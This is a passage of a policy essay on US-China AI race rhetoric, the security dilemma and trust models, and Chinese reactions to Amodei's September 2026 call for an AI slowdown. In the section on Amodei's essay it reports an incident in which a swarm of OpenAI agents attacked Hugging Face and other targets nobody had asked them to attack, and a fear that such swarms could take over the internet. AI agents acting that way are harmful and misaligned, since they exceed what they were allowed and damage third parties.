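Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh restated the case more forcefully in "The Most Dangerous Fiction", first circulated in 2025. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of China racing towards superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) adds that the existing AGI race is mostly between American companies. A collection of essays from Cambridge University, described in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, argues that the framing's accuracy matters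 less than its potential to become self-fulfilling.

Transformer gives some evidence that the story is wrong about China. The Chinese government's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, concentrates on spreading AI through the economy and doesn't mention AGI. Beijing also hasn't tried to gather the country's computing power in one place, as a state project to build AGI would probably require. Sacks reports that at a meeting in Shanghai in July 2025, a Chinese participant said the opening line of America's new Action Plan made life very hard for people in China who advocated safety guardrails. This is a single secondhand remark, but it hints at the loop, as the argument would lead us to expect.

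Americans have been talking about an AI race with China since 2017. If China still isn't racing towards AGI, nearly a decade of talk has failed to produce that race, which weakens the claim that such talk provokes one. The effect may be slow, or it may depend more on actions such as chip controls than on words. China's latest five-year plan, published in March 2026, says that the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Even if that is the beginning of a race, Chinese planners could have been reacting to the progress of American models as well as to American speeches.

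Ó hÉigeartaigh's "almost entirely" is also too strong if it covers AI competition in general, because Abiri finds a comparable habit in Beijing. Xi told the Politburo in October 2018 to take "the high ground" in core AI technologies. In July 2023 Chinese regulators dropped a plan to license all generative AI services in advance, which Abiri links to the wish to compete, though they kept strict rules on content and security assessments. Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim is more convincing about superintelligence, which Chinese leaders seldom discuss in public.

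### Whether officials needed persuading

American officials might have treated AI as a contest with China even without encouragement from companies. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative* (He and Heeks) traces the narrative largely to governments and policy experts who see AI as a security matter because it has both military and civilian uses. The first Trump administration's National Security Strategy named China as a competitor in December 2017, five years before ChatGPT. Cerny and Truex also regard China's own foreign policy under Xi as a key cause of Washington's harder line. On this view, officials had already decided that China was a rival and used the AI race story because it fitted that belief.

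According to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI sought billions of dollars in federal money in 2017 and warned US intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that the warning was just a sales pitch. In January 2025, Trump ordered an action plan to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Google's advice on the plan, sent in March, welcomed that goal in the same words, so at least in that case the company was borrowing the government's language.

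The belief that AGI might arrive soon and give its first owner permanent control came largely from outside the government. Officials probably already saw China as a rival, but researchers and company heads may have changed what they thought the rivalry was about. Rivals in trade and weapons can still agree to report accidents, or even to limit a particular technology. But if officials believe the first country to build AGI will dominate the other permanently, any slowdown looks like a risk to national survival.

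The belief that AGI is imminent didn't take hold everywhere. Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser in Trump's White House, called the idea "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Ideas from people outside government can lose influence when a new president hires advisers who reject them.

### A budget that grew and a chip policy that loosened

Military spending on AI is the best candidate for a policy that race talk helped to lock in. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Palantir, which sells data and AI software to armed forces, and Scale AI both lobbied for larger budgets to counter China, and both won large military contracts. After the presidency changed parties, the new administration's Action Plan called for the government to buy AI faster, especially for the military. A politician who proposed cutting this money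 would have to explain why America should risk falling behind, and the companies that receive it would raise the same objection publicly. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the arms race framing "a critical asset for US AI firms" because it brings them government patronage.

But the Pentagon could also have wanted more AI because AI had become more useful in war. To show that rhetoric made the policy hard to change, a researcher would have to find officials who wanted to spend less but were afraid to say so, and nobody appears to have looked for them.

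Hawkish rhetoric did not stop the Trump administration from repeatedly loosening the chip controls and approving conditional sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. The controls rested more directly than any other policy on the idea that the US is racing China on AI, since their purpose was to stop China from catching up. Critics of loosening them could also quote Vance's pledge in Paris and the Action Plan. Rendall and colleagues take the loosening as a sign that the US government isn't consistently racing.

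In Krebs and Jackson's terms, the administration had an acceptable reply. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, redefined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's", which made selling chips to a rival a way of winning. Nvidia made much the same argument, and Phenomenal World (2025) describes how American technology companies looked for foreign customers as the consensus behind the restrictions broke down. Other companies, including Dario Amodei's Anthropic, wanted tighter controls but did not get them.

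The slogan stayed in use under both policies, so it can't have determined either. Companies' financial interests seem to have mattered more. No large company profits from a smaller military AI budget, while Nvidia had a lot to gain from selling chips to China and could describe the sales as winning. An AI incident channel would cost American companies almost nothing, so they have little reason to oppose it by invoking China. A verified slowdown would threaten the income of chipmakers, data centre builders and most AI developers. Any of them that opposed it could reuse existing arguments about China, much of which the government has made itself.

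## How hostile statements change the other side's beliefs

Chinese officials can read what American politicians and companies tell each other about China, and American officials can read what Xi tells the Politburo. Even if voters let a leader drop a hawkish position as soon as it becomes inconvenient, the rival government may still remember it when deciding whether an offer to cooperate is a trap.

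Political scientists often study this suspicion through the security dilemma, in which one state's defensive steps look threatening to another, which responds in kind. John Herz coined the term in 1950. According to the Quincy Institute's *Does Anyone Still Understand the ‘Security Dilemma’?* (2022), these steps typically include building weapons, putting forces on alert and forming alliances, and neither state ends up better off. In an AI version, Washington restricts chip exports because it fears Chinese military AI. Beijing sees the restrictions as an attempt to hold back its economy and spends more on its own chips and models. Washington then takes this spending as confirmation of its fears.

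Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, argued that the security dilemma is worse when attack is easier than defence and when states can't tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. With AI, states often can't tell the two apart. For example, a model that finds flaws in software can help its owner repair them or break into someone else's computers. Since a government can learn little about a rival's motives from the rival's technology, it has more reason to look for clues in the rival's speeches.

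### Two views of a hostile rival

Robert Jervis's 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* contrasts two models of how conflicts grow. In the spiral model, both states mainly want to be safe, but each mistakes the other's fear for aggression, so threats make the conflict worse. In the deterrence model, the rival is an aggressor looking for signs of weakness, so conciliation makes the conflict worse. A speech about winning the AI race is a provocation in the spiral model but may be a useful warning in the deterrence model. Bessent's claim that America's lead brought Beijing to the table fits the deterrence model.

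Which model applies depends on what the rival wants, which can stay unclear for decades. In *Psychology and Security*, Jervis admits that he has given different answers over the years to whether the Cold War was a security dilemma. *How to Disrupt Feedback Loops of War in Beijing and Washington*, an opinion piece from Security in Context, warns about escalating reactions but also doubts that the two governments' intentions are defensive. If one government is set on dominating the other, its rival's mistrust is justified, and gentler language would not remove the reason for it.

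People under pressure seem to favour the deterrence model. *Shooting from the Hip*, by Brian Rathbun, Caleb Pomeroy and Joshua Kertzer, combined an experiment on time pressure with a study of thinking styles, a text analysis of American Cold War elites and a case study of Ronald Reagan. People who thought quickly and intuitively favoured retaliation and standing firm, while those who thought carefully tended towards diplomacy.

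Each country may also see its own faults in the other. After visiting the Soviet Union, the Russian-speaking psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner reported in 1961 that Soviets saw America much as Americans saw the Soviets. In *Perceiving a Competitor*, a US Army War College study, Abbe (2026) sees the same pattern between the United States and China. Abbe adds that Americans tend to explain behaviour by a person's fixed character, whereas East Asians consider a wider range of causes. An American might therefore take Xi's remarks on AI as proof of his character and overlook the party audience he was addressing. But Abbe also reports that Chinese observers view the United States more negatively than Americans view China, so considering more causes evidently hasn't made them more charitable.

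### Trust as a probability

Andrew Kydd's *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) treats trust as a belief about the other side's motives. To trust a rival is to think it probably prefers mutual cooperation to taking advantage of you. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, set out Kydd's model as a game in which two states each choose to cooperate or compete. A benign state gets these payoffs:

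| | Rival cooperates | Rival competes |
|---|---|---|
| **It cooperates** | 2 | −1 |
| **It competes** | 1 | 0 |

A hostile state would rather exploit a cooperating rival than cooperate with it, so in a single round it competes whatever the rival does. If t is the chance that the rival is benign and will cooperate, a benign state expects a payoff of 2t − (1 − t) from cooperating and t from competing, so it should cooperate if t is at least one half.

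The threshold depends on how much exploitation would hurt. If the loss is s instead of 1, the state should cooperate when:

t ≥ s / (1 + s)

A loss of 1.5 raises the threshold to 60%. For an incident hotline, where a dishonest partner could do little damage, the loss might be 0.1 and 9% trust would be enough. A government that feared permanent defeat if its rival cheated on a slowdown might put the loss at 9 and need 90% trust. The same hawkish speech could therefore prevent a slowdown agreement without affecting a hotline.

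### A speech and a later gesture

Suppose two listeners each think there is a 50% chance that a rival state is aggressive, and then hear it make a harsh speech. Both think an aggressive state would speak this way 90% of the time. The first listener thinks a defensive state would do so 70% of the time, because politicians everywhere talk tough. The second thinks a defensive state would do so only 20% of the time.

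For the first listener, the odds that the speaker is aggressive are now 90 to 70, or a 56% chance. For the second, they are 90 to 20, or an 82% chance.

Later the rival makes a conciliatory gesture that a defensive state would be three times as likely to make as an aggressive one. This divides the odds that the rival is aggressive by three, from 9:7 to 3:7 for the first listener and from 9:2 to 3:2 for the second.

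| Chance that the rival is aggressive | Listener who thinks harsh talk is common | Listener who thinks it is rare |
|---|---|---|
| Before the speech | 50% | 50% |
| After the speech | 56% | 82% |
| After the gesture | 30% | 60% |

If each listener will cooperate only when they put the chance of aggression at 40% or less, the first cooperates and the second doesn't. Without the speech, the gesture would have lowered both estimates to 25%, and both listeners would have cooperated.

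The first listener resembles the reader described earlier, who knows that American politicians promise to beat China whatever they intend. The second may be misreading American politics. But if defensive states speak harshly only 20% of the time, the second listener is right to be wary and the first is too relaxed.

A second gesture of the same strength would lower the more suspicious listener's estimate to 33%, low enough to cooperate. In this example, the speech delays an agreement because the rival has to make two gestures instead of one, and some negotiations end before the second.

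Repetition can mislead even the first listener. Ten politicians repeating a slogan because it is popular provide little more evidence than one. If the first listener treated all ten speeches as independent evidence, their estimate of the chance of aggression would rise from 50% to about 93%.

The calculation also assumes that people weigh new evidence correctly and that the order in which they receive it doesn't matter. A gesture followed by a speech would leave them with the same beliefs as a speech followed by a gesture. Experiments suggest that real people revise their beliefs less readily than the calculation assumes.

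### How people read signals in experiments

Kydd argued that two benign states can overcome any amount of initial mistrust if they start with a small step of the right size. The step must be risky enough that a hostile state would rather cheat immediately than wait for a chance to gain more, but safe enough for a benign state to try. States that trust each other less must start with a smaller step.

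Yoder and Haynes tested this with 321 people at Purdue University, nearly all undergraduates, who played a two-round version of the game for money. Before each game, players learned the chance that their partner had benign incentives, which was one in three, one in two or two in three. The stakes in the first round ranged from one-fifth to twice those in the second.

Pairs of benign players cooperated most in the second round when the first-round stakes were middling, as Kydd's theory predicts. Contrary to the theory, initial trust also mattered a lot. When the chance of a benign partner was only one in three, benign pairs failed to cooperate 60% to 80% of the time, even after middling stakes. If hawkish rhetoric lowers trust before talks begin, this result suggests that a well-chosen first step won't fully repair the damage. The experiment didn't test whether rhetoric lowers trust, because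 players couldn't talk to each other and the researchers set the initial level of trust by stating the odds.

*Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek, 2024) used survey experiments in China and the United States to test whether asking people to see things from the rival's side would ease the dilemma. Both publics showed the kind of thinking that drives it, the Chinese especially strongly. Taking the other country's perspective did change people's policy preferences, but often towards escalation. According to *Effort versus accuracy* (Landau-Wells, 2024), the direction depended on what they already believed about the adversary. For example, a Chinese respondent who imagines the view from Washington and concludes that Americans want to keep China down would have no reason to favour a softer policy.

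The finding isn't settled. *Patriotism or Pressure?* (2025), which uses replication data from surveys and experiments in the two countries, reports that perspective-taking reduced support for escalation. But Quek, of the University of Hong Kong, and Mark Bell surveyed both publics in early 2020 and mid-2023 and found that prompting people to think about economic ties, nuclear weapons or the other side's own fears did not easily reduce their sense of threat.

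People may be bad at imagining fears they don't share. Landau-Wells asked some Americans why climate change or illegal immigration felt dangerous to them, and asked others to guess the answers of people who were worried. The guessers beat chance only if they also thought the issue was dangerous. By analogy, a Chinese official who finds American fears of Chinese AI absurd may be unable to work out what those fears are, and may decide that they are an excuse.

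Great powers may also feel threatened more easily than weak states. In survey experiments in China and the United States, *The Damocles Delusion* found that people assigned to lead a powerful imaginary country felt more threatened by a neighbour seeking dangerous weapons than people assigned to lead a weak one. In China, feeling powerful also made people's sense of threat depend more on what they already believed about the neighbour's aims.

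### First impressions and selective attention

A government's view of a rival rarely depends on one person's judgement. In *Diplomacy by Committee* (2025), Carly Wayne, Mitsuru Mukaigawara, Kertzer and Marcus Holmes compared how groups and individuals judged an adversary's resolve, meaning its willingness to stand firm. Groups started with higher estimates than individuals and changed them less after new information. In small groups, first impressions may matter more than any later signal, even one the adversary sacrifices something to send.

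This is some of the best evidence that hostile words could have a lasting effect. If groups judge aims as they judge resolve, a committee that settled on an estimate of 82% after a harsh speech might barely react to a gesture that should lower it to 60%. But an experimental session is very different from years of diplomacy. Governments also replace their committees, and officials who take over after an election may form a new first impression.

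Leaders also pay selective attention to evidence about an adversary. Keren Yarhi-Milo's *Knowing the Adversary* (2014) examined how British leaders judged Nazi Germany and how the Carter and Reagan administrations judged the Soviet Union. Leaders relied heavily on vivid information, such as their impressions of the other leader in meetings, and on evidence that fit their existing views, while intelligence agencies concentrated on military capabilities. Lin and Ralston (2026), in *The Elusive Consensus*, cite Yarhi-Milo for the point that differences in training help produce such disagreements.

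Both groups might overlook a routine speech about AI leadership, because it is neither vivid nor a measure of military strength. An insult or a memorable threat is more likely to reach the leader, and an adviser who already distrusts the rival can make sure it does.

Lin and Ralston also tested how Americans respond to Chinese statements. In December 2022 they surveyed 1,270 foreign policy experts, including former officials, and 1,931 members of the public. Respondents read that Foreign Minister Wang Yi had called concerns about China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme in Africa overstated. The reasons given for his claim varied between respondents, and some saw none. Respondents then rated the threat from 0 to 6.

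When Wang gave China's restructuring or cancelling of African debts as his reason, think-tank researchers rated the threat about 0.5 points lower. When he complained of American "double-standards", former policymakers and the public rated it about 0.23 points higher. None of the statements reassured the former policymakers, who were already the most worried group. A Chinese complaint about "AI hegemonism" might therefore alarm American officials a little, while a friendly statement might not reassure them. But the effects were small, and each came from a single statement about infrastructure.

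### Who speaks for a government

Before a statement can reveal what a government intends, the listener has to know whether it comes from the government at all. China specialists often rank Chinese sources by authority. Michael Swaine, an American analyst, divides them into three levels:

- **Authoritative:** leaders' speeches, ministry statements, and editorials in the party newspaper, *People's Daily*
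- **Quasi-authoritative:** *People's Daily* articles under institutional pen names such as Zhong Sheng, which the paper uses for international affairs
- **Non-authoritative:** articles that scholars and other commentators sign with their own names

By this standard, Xi's remarks to the Politburo count for far more than Xiao Qian's appeals for cooperation. An American who ignores the ranking might mistake an angry column for Chinese government policy, or a friendly professor's essay for an official offer. But the ranking only measures official backing, and an authoritative statement can still be insincere or meant for another audience. Jinghan Zeng argued in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021) that the central government describes AI as a security matter partly to mobilise local governments, companies and the public.

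American sources are harder to rank. A Chinese reader may assume that a prominent think tank wouldn't publicly contradict its government, because many prominent Chinese institutes belong to a ministry, a party body or a state university. The assumption has some basis, since several officials connected with the October 2022 chip controls had worked at the think tank CSET at the same time.

Statements by company heads are at least as hard to interpret. Zuckerberg has commercial reasons to talk about geopolitical rivals whatever the White House is planning, so such talk should barely change Beijing's estimate of Washington's intentions. A reader who mistook it for official policy might react like the second listener and raise their estimate from 50% to 82%. Another reader might hear the same slogan from the president, two companies and a think tank, and count it as four pieces of evidence instead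 of one. Beijing faced a similar question in September 2026, when Dario Amodei called for a slowdown and it had to judge how much this friendlier message revealed about Washington's intentions.

Nobody appears to have measured how often Chinese officials make these mistakes. The few available examples suggest that some Chinese experts know which American statements are official. The Shanghai meeting participant whom Samm Sacks described complained about the opening line of the Action Plan. Xiao (2026), in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, likewise traces the language of winning the AI race to US government documents. If these examples are typical, official statements are enough to cause alarm, even without similar statements from company heads.

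### What a Chinese scholar hears in "AI race"

Race language could feed a security dilemma. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao argues that if policymakers believe one country's gain is always the other's loss, they will interpret even precautions as offensive moves, and people who propose cooperation will look as though they are giving up an advantage.

In the essay on distrust, Xiao adds that Western governments often expect rules and transparency to build trust over time, while China's diplomatic culture more often treats trust as a precondition for cooperation. Without trust, working closely on sensitive technology can seem riskier than not working together at all. If so, hostile language would do more damage in Beijing than Kydd's theory implies, because Chinese officials would be reluctant to take even the small first step. But Xiao thinks the dangers of AI are changing this attitude, and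 that limited cooperation can begin before trust is established.

Xiao's essays are weak evidence of what Chinese leaders believe, because Xiao wants more cooperation and was writing for foreign readers. Xiao also treats race language as part of a broader American shift towards regarding AI as a security matter. That shift included export controls, which alone may have been enough to cause the mistrust.

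### Whether deeds explain the mistrust

Beijing already knows that Washington restricts chip sales, sanctions Chinese companies and spends heavily on its armed forces. Suppose an aggressive state is three times as likely to impose such controls as a state that isn't. The controls alone would then raise Beijing's estimate of the chance that Washington is aggressive from 50% to 75%. A common harsh speech, which moved the first listener from 50% to 56%, would add only about 4 points more.

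In October 1950, American forces in Korea crossed the 38th parallel into the North. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro) cites the historical argument that the crossing convinced Mao Zedong of America's aggressive aims, and that he therefore dismissed its later promises of restraint.

Powers and Strange (2023) compared words and deeds directly in *Can Rising Powers Reassure?*. In 2021, they described an imaginary, undemocratic rising power to 813 staff of American think tanks and advocacy groups and 551 members of the public. In some versions, the country's foreign aid followed international good practice, and in others it mainly helped wealthy elites. Separately, its leaders said they were satisfied or dissatisfied with how the major economic institutions were run. The table shows, in percentage points, how much difference the aid to elites and the dissatisfied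 statements each made.

| Response | Bad behaviour: experts | Bad behaviour: public | Dissatisfied words: experts | Dissatisfied words: public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees a threat to US security | +26.7 | +16.9 | +6.4 | +9.2 |
| Expects it to change international rules in ways that hurt the US | +27.2 | +18.9 | +14.5 | +18.1 |
| Would allow it more influence | −24.1 | −15.4 | −2.2 (not significant) | about −1 (not significant) |

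A country's behaviour generally mattered more than its leaders' words, and only behaviour changed what people were willing to concede. The effect of words depended on behaviour. When the country behaved badly, just over half the experts saw a threat whatever its leaders said. When it behaved well, statements of dissatisfaction raised the share who saw a threat by 14.9 points among both experts and the public.

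If Chinese officials react as the experiment's participants did, hawkish American rhetoric does little harm while American policy is already hostile. It does more harm when Washington softens its policy, which is when cooperation becomes possible. This extrapolates a long way from the experiment, in which Americans judged a rising power's aid policy. The dissatisfied leaders in the experiment were also much milder than a government that promises "global dominance".

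Something similar may have happened with Nvidia's H20, a less powerful AI chip designed for the Chinese market. In July 2025 the Trump administration moved to let Nvidia resume selling it to China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. The *Financial Times* reported in August that some senior Chinese leaders found this insulting, and that regulators then discouraged companies from buying the chip. The report relied on unnamed sources, and Beijing already wanted its companies to use Chinese chips, so it may have welcomed the excuse. Still, Chinese leaders could have seen the decision as a concession if Lutnick hadn't described it as a way to make China dependent on the United States.

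A statement can also make a hostile measure look worse. Three weeks before the October 2022 chip controls, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. Beijing could have read the controls alone as a narrow attempt to keep chips from the Chinese military. Sullivan's remark made it easier to believe that Washington wanted to hold back China's whole chip industry. Beijing might well have believed this anyway, given how broad the controls were.

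Rival governments mistrust each other mostly because of what they do, but what they say also matters. Governments must decide what a rival's actions mean, and the rival's own explanation is one of the few clues they have.

A state's power can also make its promises of restraint harder to believe, and softer rhetoric would not solve that problem. Cebul and colleagues asked Americans to imagine a confrontation with China. When the scenario made China more powerful, respondents found its threats more believable but its promises of restraint less believable. By the same logic, a United States that had achieved dominance in AI would find it harder to convince Beijing that it wouldn't exploit an agreement. A record of restraint made China's promises more believable in the experiment, so how each government handles the first incident reports it receives could affect trust more than what it says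 about them.

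## Beijing's response to the September 2026 appeal for an AI slowdown

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay arguing that the AI industry should slow down and that Washington should try to coordinate with China. Amodei had defended limits on chip sales to China since early 2025. Chinese officials, newspapers and AI researchers reacted within days, many of them angrily. Their reaction is the closest available test of whether a hawkish record discredits a later appeal for cooperation. The test is imperfect because Amodei doesn't speak for the US government and his essay also asked for tighter restrictions on China.

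### Amodei's record on China

In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model good enough to make many Americans doubt that chip controls were working. Amodei replied in an essay that they were. He thought China's access to millions of advanced chips would decide whether the world stayed "unipolar", with the United States dominant in AI, or became "bipolar", according to Maginative's *Anthropic's CEO Defends U.S. Export Controls*. He also wrote that China should share in AI's benefits for science, medicine and quality of life, and that the goal of the controls was "to prevent them from gaining military dominance", in a passage quoted in Kowatek's *Anthropic's CEO says DeepSeek shows US export rules are working*. That February, in an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, he discussed the tension between chip controls and wanting AI to help everyone,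 and gave a message to Chinese engineers.

A year later he was using harsher language. According to TBPN Digest (2026), he told Davos in January 2026 that giving China access to the best chips was like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Nuclear weapons have no medical use, so the comparison dropped the distinction he had made in 2025. Semafor summarised his 19,000-word essay from the same month as saying that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe.

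His company, Anthropic, took the same position. It published two scenarios for 2028, one in which democracies have a commanding lead and one in which China is close behind, and urged policymakers to secure the first by tightening chip controls. It asked for tighter controls again in July 2026, according to *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026). Anthropic said Chinese rivals were catching up through unauthorised distillation, or training a model on the outputs of someone else's model.

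Amodei's support for a slowdown was recent. In the September essay he wrote that proposals to pause AI made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them with the extra time. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This objection had nothing to do with China, and he could change his mind as the models improved. But Chinese readers probably knew him as an advocate of chip controls long before he advocated slowing down.

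### What he proposed in September

The essay came out the same week that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, announced his resignation. In a post on 9 September, he accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. The post received about 170 million views (Smith, 2026, *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*).

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and progress had sped up sharply since about the summer. And in a recent incident, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and other targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet. He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

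1. AI companies give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that someone can check whether the companies keep their safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

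The essay was much less conciliatory toward China than the third step might suggest. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes Amodei agreeing with Scott Bessent that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". Amodei argued that projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would take safety risks that American companies were carefully preventing. Even if those projects avoided an accident, he wrote, they could use AI to dominate democracies militarily, for example with drones.

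He therefore wanted Washington to block sales of powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to act against smuggling, distillation and Chinese use of data centres abroad. He predicted that these measures would "widen America's lead significantly" over the next three to five years. He also wrote that a global slowdown would need cooperation from China, "the autocratic country with by far the most advanced AI capabilities".

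Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis quickly agreed with him, but President Donald Trump said that "very negative forces" were exaggerating the danger and that he wanted America to stay ahead of China.

Amodei kept the same combination of proposals after Beijing's response. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November, he describes the third step as seeking coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls" (Amodei, 2026). He praises the White House for setting up an incident hotline with China, but most of his proposals concern American legislation. He rejects a pause as neither feasible nor desirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

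### How officials and state media replied

China's foreign ministry gave the clearest and mildest official reply. Asked about the essay at the ministry's regular press conference on 14 September, spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that all parties should work together on AI and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*). In the quoted remarks, Guo criticised the way Amodei made his case but did not reject a slowdown.

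Reports conflict about what the commerce ministry was responding to. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, wrote that the ministry called the essay "further proof" of an American pursuit of "technological hegemony in AI", and concluded that it had treated a company head's blog post as White House policy. But ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic CEO Criticized Over Anti-China AI Stance* (2026), which summarises coverage in the Global Times, describes the ministry as answering American accusations of distillation. This is more plausible, since those accusations are a trade dispute, which the ministry handles. The episode is therefore poor evidence that Chinese officials thought Amodei was speaking for the US government.

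The Global Times, a state-backed tabloid, was much harsher than the foreign ministry. Its editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook" whose real purpose was to curb China's AI development and exclude China from global AI governance, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). China specialists give less weight to the tabloid's tone than to a ministry's.

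Global Times also published a news report, *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), with comments from three Chinese experts. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms policy commentator, called Amodei's position hostile and contradictory. Xiang said Amodei admitted that a global slowdown needed China but wanted to cut off its chips and widen America's lead. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher who once worked with Amodei, said technology companies have an incentive to make AI sound more powerful and dangerous than it is, because an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" and rises in value if people believe AI will decide the fate of civilisation.

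The third expert was Xiao Qian, a Tsinghua scholar who wants more US–China cooperation on AI safety. Xiao told the Global Times that Amodei wanted more restrictions to protect Anthropic from competition with Chinese open-source models. Even a supporter of cooperation attributed the appeal to commercial self-interest, which is a bad sign for it, though the newspaper chose whom to interview and which remarks to print.

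The report softened the essay in one place by quoting the phrase about China's "most advanced AI capabilities" without the words "the autocratic country", which turned a description of China among autocracies into something closer to a compliment. State media were evidently not trying to repeat every insult.

### What Chinese AI researchers thought

A verified slowdown would need the cooperation of researchers at Chinese AI companies, even though they don't make foreign policy. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang 2026, in ChinaTalk) describes how distrustful some of these researchers have become. On 13 September, Liu Shengyu, who works at DeepSeek, wrote in a viral blog post that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share advanced AI cheaply and openly. He also wrote that Anthropic controlling the best AI would be as serious as "letting Hitler get the atomic bomb before the Allies".

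Comments on the post and on Chinese technology forums overwhelmingly supported it. Some called Anthropic "techno-fascist", and others dismissed Amodei's warnings about major AI risks as an old scare story. Business media, including the state-owned Yicai, covered the post sympathetically. DeepSeek did not endorse the post or ask Liu to take it down.

Zhang thinks Chinese technologists used to see Americans in the field as people much like themselves, interested in technology and practical about business. They have now found that some Americans believe they are fighting a new Cold War. According to Zhang, the technologists are starting to conclude that the American AI community is "motivated by nothing more than anti-Chinese ideology". But Zhang also describes explaining Amodei's views to a Chinese conference-goer in Seoul that summer. The man was baffled that someone could support chip controls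 simply because they believed in democracy and the power of AI. Many Chinese analysts look instead for a commercial motive or a coordinated plot.

Liu's post also contains an opening for cooperation. He wrote that AI would probably match or beat him at his own speciality within a year, and that he kept working only because other companies would build the same thing if he stopped. He called this a "cruel arms race". A mutual slowdown is meant to fix that situation. Liu seems to dislike it as much as Amodei does, but he doesn't want a slowdown to leave Anthropic in the lead.

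### Chinese agreement about the danger

Several of the Chinese critics accepted that advanced AI is dangerous. Liu Shaoshan said people should take its long-term risks seriously. The Global Times editorial argued against Amodei by warning that excluding China would increase the "risks of loss of control in global AI development", an argument that depends on those risks being real.

The most senior official to comment was Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, who published an essay on AI risks the day after Amodei's. He called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage them. Thorbecke (2026), in *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China*, points out that Chen did not mention human extinction. Chen worried most about deepfakes and influence operations that could damage social stability, and then about cyberattacks that expose personal information.

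Chen's priorities have little in common with Amodei's except cyberattacks. Chen's priorities would justify an agreement to report incidents or to stop criminals from using powerful models. But a government worried mainly about deepfakes has less reason to hold back its best developers, because people can already make convincing deepfakes with existing models.

### Three explanations for the hostility

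Zhang's article is the best evidence that some critics distrusted Amodei's appeal because of what he had said before. Its subtitle calls him "the boy who cried wolf", and Zhang suggests that Liu Shengyu probably saw the Hitler comparison as a fair answer to Amodei's accusations against the Chinese system. But crying wolf means giving false alarms, and some of the online commenters were tired of warnings about AI itself, so a speaker who had never mentioned China could have met the same distrust. It also isn't clear that Liu was responding to the September essay, which had come out only the day before.

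Many of the critics cited commercial motives instead. The Global Times also quoted American sceptics, including the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who accused Amodei of trying to concentrate power in Anthropic. Palihapitiya had no reason to be offended by remarks about North Korea, but a company head who asks the government to restrict competitors will be suspected of self-interest in any country.

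The restrictions the essay calls for explain the response of state media better than Amodei's record on China does. The Global Times counted 12 mentions of China in the essay and quoted its prediction of a wider American lead. Xiang could have complained about a contradiction just as easily if Amodei had never spoken about China before. The editorial attacked "technological barriers", so it could have made much the same argument against a politely worded request for chip controls.

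This is only partly good news for hawkish speakers, because the warning about a Chinese lead was itself hawkish rhetoric and gave Chinese critics an explanation of what the chip controls were for. Amodei's record also made the restrictions hard for him to leave out. He had told CBS News that he had "a hawkish position on China" (Shultz, 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*). If he had suddenly stopped asking for chip controls, Chinese readers might have suspected a trick, and American supporters of the controls might have stopped listening.

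Beijing might also have refused any American proposal for a slowdown. Amodei wrote that America could keep its lead in a coordinated slowdown, and a government that is behind has a reason to reject an arrangement that would keep it behind.

But Beijing was still willing to discuss AI safety. When Guo spoke, the two governments were already planning talks on the risks of the most advanced models. Before those talks, the Center for American Progress, a liberal Washington think tank, saw signs of an opening and urged both governments to discuss loss of control and the pace of development. Within two weeks of Guo's remarks, they had agreed to set up a line for reporting serious incidents. The hostile coverage of the essay evidently didn't stop them from agreeing to this least demanding kind of cooperation.

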